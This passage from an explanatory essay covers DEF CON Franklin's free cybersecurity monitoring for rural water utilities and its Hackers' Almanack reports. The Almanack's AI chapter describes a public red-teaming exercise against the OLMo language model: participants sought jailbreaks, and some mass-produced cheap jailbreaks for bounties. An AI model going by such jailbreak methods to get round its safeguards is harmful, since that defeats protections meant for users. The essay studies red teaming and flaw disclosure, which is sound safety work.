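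The centre began in Maryland, where it looked for rural utilities that needed help, particularly those that supply military facilities. That focus is odd, since Braun founded the project partly because utilities serving the military already got most of the government's attention.

The weak point is the response to alerts. Braun complains that the government can send warnings all day to the man who also runs the Fourth of July parade, and nobody will act on them. The same man will now receive the MDR firm's report. He can ask a volunteer for help, but the volunteer has a day job and may not be free in time to stop an attack. The service's value therefore depends largely on how far the firms will go in stopping attacks themselves. Monitoring also tends to catch intruders after they have got in, whereas a new password might have kept them out, so utilities still need the basic work of the first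 two tiers.

Demand has grown quickly. On 20 November 2026 the centre announced that it was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, 2026). The number of utilities is less clear. Teale's *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (2026) reported that more than 100 had contacted the centre, while Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026) put the number at nearly 100 and added that the first systems were already being monitored around the clock. The total in MATR's *Free Cybersecurity Support Now Available for Rural Water Utilities* (2026) includes utilities that have only "expressed interest".

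So the headlines about utilities "signing up" exaggerate, and the number with working protection is probably much smaller than 100. Still, about a hundred enquiries in fifteen weeks is a big change for a project that had reached 21 utilities in 21 months. The attacks must have persuaded many operators who had wondered why a foreign government would care about them. But a hundred utilities are only 0.2% of the total, and Braun wants to reach tens of thousands.

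### Volunteers, public money and binding rules

Critics could fairly object that volunteers can't replace public funding or enforceable standards, that occasional visits don't provide continuous protection, and that volunteers' recommendations come without the money or staff to carry them out. Braun agrees with most of this, but says small utilities have nothing better for now. He told The Record in 2025 that their choice is "one of our volunteers or nothing", rather than a volunteer or a company like CrowdStrike.

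He was mostly right at the time, but utilities now have other offers of help. *Texas launches cyber defense for Texas water supply* (WaterTechOnline, 2026) reports that the state's governor and the White House's National Cyber Director launched Project Watershed 250, which gives water utilities free cyber defence resources. In October, Dragos, the consulting firm Accenture and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, committed $10 million to help up to 500 utilities, Greig reported. That programme also covers electricity and gas, so most small water systems will get nothing from it.

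A rough estimate of the cost is $20,000 per utility. At that price, protecting all of the roughly 45,000 small water systems would cost $900 million. The real figure could be well above or below that, since the $10 million pays for products and training that the Water Watch Center may not need, and monitoring costs money every year. But no likely combination of donors would cover it. Braun said that if the government doesn't step in, "none of this is going to work".

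Little of the available federal money reaches small towns. In August 2025 projectfranklin.bsky.social complained that a new $9 million EPA grant was open only to systems serving more than 10,000 people. Nicole Tisdale helped design the main federal cybersecurity grant for states and towns while at the White House. In *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* (2026), prepared for a House subcommittee, she argued that the grant makes a town contribute money first and wait for repayment, and that it favours applicants with professional grant writers. After the July attacks, AWWA (2026) asked Congress for cybersecurity funding.

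The attacks also strengthened calls for minimum standards, according to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026). The NRWA, which helped defeat the EPA's 2023 attempt to set them, has argued that such rules force utilities to raise prices. The argument has some merit. Tisdale, who has no stake in a water utility, also warns against mandates that come without help, and says that security tools cost three to five times as much per person in small communities. At $20,000 per utility, protection would cost about $13 per resident in Wilder, which a town could probably afford, but $200 per resident in a village of 100.

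Cost is a much weaker argument against the simplest rules. Changing a default password takes a few minutes, and taking a controller off the open internet is often cheap, although an operator may need somebody to show them how. A rule requiring only these two steps would have made the July attacks much harder and would apply to thousands of utilities that no volunteer will visit for years. Somebody would still have to check that they complied. The Record reported that New York and several other states have paired their water cybersecurity rules with grants that pay for the required defences. Such grants answer most of the NRWA's objection.

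Franklin is badly placed to argue for this because it advertised its help in a 2025 press release as having "no mandates, no red tape", and it depends on the NRWA for access to the utilities. Braun instead asks Congress for money through the Farm Bill contract that the NRWA already holds, and the two partners have no reason to disagree about that.

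## Turning hackers' research into policy advice in the Hackers' Almanack

Franklin can call for regulation more freely in the Almanack, which it produces without the NRWA. In the first edition, for instance, the editors suggest rules that would give cloud providers more reason to care about their customers' security.

Braun and Moss started the Almanack because they thought policymakers rarely received DEF CON's research in a form they could use. In his foreword, Braun compares cyberspace to nineteenth-century Central Asia, where Britain and Russia gained ground only when they worked with local leaders who knew the terrain. Moss writes in the epilogue that many security problems raise social and regulatory questions that technical experts can't settle alone, so the Almanack uses plain language for non-experts. Braun doesn't think other conferences fill the gap, and told Forcepoint that he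 still hears the same speeches he heard in 2012 about public-private partnerships, information sharing and the workforce.

### From conference talk to policy takeaway

After DEF CON 32, a small team of Harris School students and technologists from the conference gathered findings and worked out what they meant for policy. Braun says the team separates hacks that matter to society from those that are merely clever. For the second edition, he listened to 20 to 30% of the talks after the conference and others on the team did much the same, so the selection depends heavily on a few people's taste.

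The first edition of the Hackers' Almanack has four main themes and a final chapter for everything else. Most entries describe a talk in a few paragraphs, followed by a "policy takeaway". DEF CON Franklin thanks twenty speakers and village organisers for helping to review and edit the text. Their review should have caught technical mistakes, but speakers have little reason to object when an editor overstates the importance of their work. The acknowledgements mention no outside reviewer who might have challenged the takeaways.

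Franklin released the report on 6 February 2025, six months after the conference, at a lunch on Pennsylvania Avenue in Washington. According to GovFresh's notice of the event, everyone who came would get a copy.

### The AI chapter

The first chapter is headlined "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, and governments had been urging AI companies to do it. The chapter draws on the second Generative Red Team exercise, which the conference's AI Village ran in August 2024. Nearly 500 people took part, and 48 of them shared $7,850 in bounties.

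The first exercise, in 2023, had the White House as a partner and rewarded one-off prompts that drew unwanted answers from several AI models. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the second as "less flashy and more procedural". Its only target was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants had to show that OLMo behaved differently from what its model card said, a model card being the document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs.

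*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how this worked. The organisers wrote a card with deliberately unachievable claims, including that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. Most participants typed their prompts into a web page, which logged every prompt and answer so that nobody could report only the failures. Participants then wrote a report arguing that the answers contradicted the card. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card.

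The panel received 200 reports and sent most of them back at the first check. Many hackers had found a single jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, and expected a reward, as they would for a flaw in ordinary software. But a language model's answers vary at random, so one bad answer doesn't show how often the model fails. On the first day the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for proof of a systematic failure. Hackers could then mass-produce $50 jailbreaks, so the panel stopped paying for those at the end of that day. One security engineer, frustrated at first, learned to prove systematic failures and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues put the total payout at $7,400, slightly below the figure in the Almanack, which came out later and may include late payments.

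Sven Cattell, who leads the AI Village, ran both exercises and concluded that nobody can currently red team a model properly in public. Ordinary evaluations test for problems somebody has already thought of, and no team can write tests for every use of a language model. Red teaming is supposed to find the remaining problems, but testers can call an unexpected answer a failure only if somebody has written down what the model should do, and most model cards don't include this. Cattell adds that "red teaming" an AI model usually just means running evaluations before release and reporting the results.

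For example, a policy researcher in the exercise got OLMo to give legal advice, some of it invented. The model card seemed to allow this use, but the Allen Institute had ruled it out in another document that the participants hadn't seen. The panel corrected the card during the event.

Cattell's remedy comes from ordinary software, where an outsider who finds a flaw tells the vendor first and gives it time to fix the problem before telling the public. Since 1999 a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), has listed known flaws. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a version for AI six months before the exercise. In the Almanack, Cattell says developers should start by stating a model's intended uses and restrictions, and should agree on standard formats for evaluations. Outsiders could then report a flaw by giving statistical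 proof that a safeguard fails too easily in a declared use. They could also challenge the evaluations. Cattell accepts that hackers will always be able to break these models, but wants each break to be "expensive and short lived".

Shostack, the editor, questions this remedy in an appendix on disclosure. If a hacker publishes a flaw in Windows Server, every company that runs the software is at risk until Microsoft releases a fix, which is a good reason to tell Microsoft first. He points out that a flaw in an AI system often affects only the company that runs it. His argument works well for a chatbot on one company's servers, but it is weaker for a model like OLMo, which anyone can download and build into a product, and for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models at once.

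Cattell's proposal is mostly concerned with finding flaws after release, while the editors' policy takeaway is that companies should decide what an AI system should and shouldn't do before building it, then design and test it accordingly. They compare this to the "secure by design" campaign of the cybersecurity agency CISA and to the Food and Drug Administration's 48 pages of guidance on medical devices. They also want improvements to the underlying models, and suspect that companies prefer to talk about whole systems because it protects their trade secrets. But their only direct request is for the AI and security communities to develop methods of analysis together, so the takeaway doesn't tell officials what to do.

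Defenders of red teaming can reply that hardly anyone proposes to rely on it alone. McGregor and colleagues, who include Cattell himself, call it a complement to outside audits, impact assessments and public consultation. Without it, they write, "AI systems are tested on citizens themselves." Their exercise also found jailbreaks that the Allen Institute hadn't known about. And some failures are clearly unintended even without a model card to consult, such as a chatbot explaining how to commit a serious crime.

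This reply refutes the headline but not most of Cattell's argument. The panel often struggled to decide whether an answer was harmful, since the same information can be fine for one user and dangerous for another, and a developer's written intentions would help settle such cases. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues also found it unclear what "red teaming" means and what role it can play in regulation. Cattell never wanted to abolish red teaming, and he thinks hackers who get bounties "can do an amazing job" of it.

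Since then, some of the people behind the exercise have built part of what he asked for. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found them still fragmented. One form has seven fields and another has 53, only three systems accept anonymous reports, and many AI researchers didn't know where to send a report. FLARE-AI is a single form that can send the same report to several developers and incident databases. The team developed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and CERT and MITRE, which coordinate reports of software flaws. The form solves the problem of where to report, but developers still have no duty to fix the flaws reported to them.

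Opinions differ on how far red teaming has improved. In *DEF CON 33*, a post for the security company HackerOne, Bozdemir wrote that discussion at the 2025 conference had moved from defining AI red teaming to making it repeatable. HackerOne sells such testing, so it benefits if customers think the definition is settled. Braun said in May 2026 that the industry still had no agreed definition of AI security.

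### Ransomware and the other themes

The more radical ransomware chapter describes how Vangelis Stykas, a researcher, broke into the web panels that ransomware gangs use to run their attacks. He read their messages and passed decryption keys to victims, who could then recover their files without paying. According to DEF CON Franklin, he also stopped a campaign by the BlackCat group and saved four companies from being held to ransom. The editors conclude that governments have failed against an industry that takes in more than $1 billion a year and often operates from countries that will never extradite anyone. They want governments to stop threatening people like Stykas with prosecution and start helping them, for example by telling them which systems to leave alone.

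The report itself gives the best reason for caution. A company that hacks its attacker may discover that it has hacked a foreign state, which may blame the US government for the intrusion. The editors mention that this could accidentally start a third world war. They answer that Stykas does something "more nuanced" than hacking back, but they don't define the difference, and a foreign government watching an intruder in its network couldn't easily see it. They also don't explain how officials would choose whom to trust with a list of systems under investigation.

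The lack of reliable data also makes it difficult to show that governments have failed to stop ransomware, or that vigilantes would do better. The editors admit that nobody keeps an authoritative list of incidents and that it can be hard to tell whether attacks are rising or falling. Their more modest suggestion, to collect and publish data on attacks as public health agencies do on disease, would be a sensible first step with little risk of starting a war.

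Another chapter covers the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which AI systems find and repair software flaws. The systems found 22 planted flaws and fixed 15. One team also found a real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and SQLite's developers fixed it in about a week. The biohacking chapter describes a collective that says it can make a hepatitis C drug at home for $300 per course of treatment, compared with the manufacturer's $84,000. The editors like the price but worry about errors and sabotage, and they mostly raise questions for regulators.

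An amateur chemist could follow a recipe that is wrong or that somebody has tampered with, and nobody could trace the bad batch.

The final chapter collects shorter items on Bluetooth flaws in 22 cars, insecure home modems and electronic lockers, the security of electric vehicle charging, weaknesses in voting equipment and Franklin's own water pilot. In the entry on modems, the editors think government has to step in because internet providers and manufacturers are each waiting for the other to replace an insecure standard.

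### The second edition

DEF CON announced the second Almanack on 12 February 2026, according to *Call for Hosts* (2026), a page of its conference news. The process seems to have changed little. Shostack was still the editor, and the report again came out about six months after the conference.

The first edition of the Almanack treated AI mainly as something to secure or a tool for defenders, while the second starts with AI as a weapon. A release from the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2026) lists AI agents that solved hacking challenges and found previously unknown flaws, along with cloned voices of air traffic controllers. Braun's favourite example is a man who entered an AI system in a hacking contest and left it to run by itself. It finished in the top 10%, even though he had started it late.

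Braun told Forcepoint that the editors had planned to call the chapter "AI red teaming is still bullshit", with a second half about AI winning contests. Moss thought this was too confusing, so they chose something simpler. The emphasis on attack proved relevant, because by May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had made AI hacking a general concern in policy circles. Braun could fairly say that DEF CON had been discussing it for most of a year, although six months of that time passed before the Almanack appeared.

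Braun wants industry, government, academics and hackers to write a short list of security controls for AI. Courts could then treat the list as the standard of reasonable care when someone sues a company that ignored it. His proposal is more specific than anything in the first AI chapter. According to the Harris School's release, the Almanack itself calls for standards bodies outside government.

A new theme, which Shostack titled "Power", covers technology that helps people resist authoritarian governments. One project made digital copies of art in Ukrainian museums after the Russian invasion. A set of talks covered mesh networks of cheap radios that pass messages to each other, which could keep people in Taiwan communicating if China cut the undersea cables. Braun wants human rights groups to run this work because he thinks a government sponsor would undermine it. The first edition had discussed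 helping an alliance of democracies win, so the intended readers now include people who distrust governments. Other chapters cover criminal groups and infrastructure, such as ships with outdated systems.

On crime, the first edition blamed the threat of prosecution for holding hackers back, but the press release for the second describes the obstacle as a failure of imagination, not a legal problem. Braun now suggests that hackers work as confidential informants for the FBI, which he says has only a few dozen people working on ransomware. This would reduce the risk of escalation, because an agent could tell a hacker to avoid a particular system. But many hackers are wary and ask whether the government would later use them against migrants or political dissidents.

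### Influence on policy

Franklin has done the part of this task it controls by publishing a readable report every year. The first edition got some attention. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) appeared within a week, and Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* brought the story to a technical audience. Both focused on the AI chapter, so the rude headline probably helped. The timing was only partly favorable. Heads of state were meeting in Paris that week to discuss AI, but Axios noted that the Trump administration and technology companies were giving AI safety less priority.

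No law, agency document or legislative hearing is known to cite either Almanack, though a mention in a committee's records would be easy to miss, and officials may have used an idea without crediting it. FLARE-AI continues Cattell's programme, but it was built by researchers, not a government, and it builds on work that he and his colleagues published before the Almanack existed. When the second edition came out, Moss still described it as an open question whether policymakers would act on the hackers' warnings.

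This is partly because few of the recommendations name an agency, a law to amend or a deadline. The informant proposal is easier to act on because the FBI already works with informants. Braun has described the hackers' objections to it, but not any response from the FBI.
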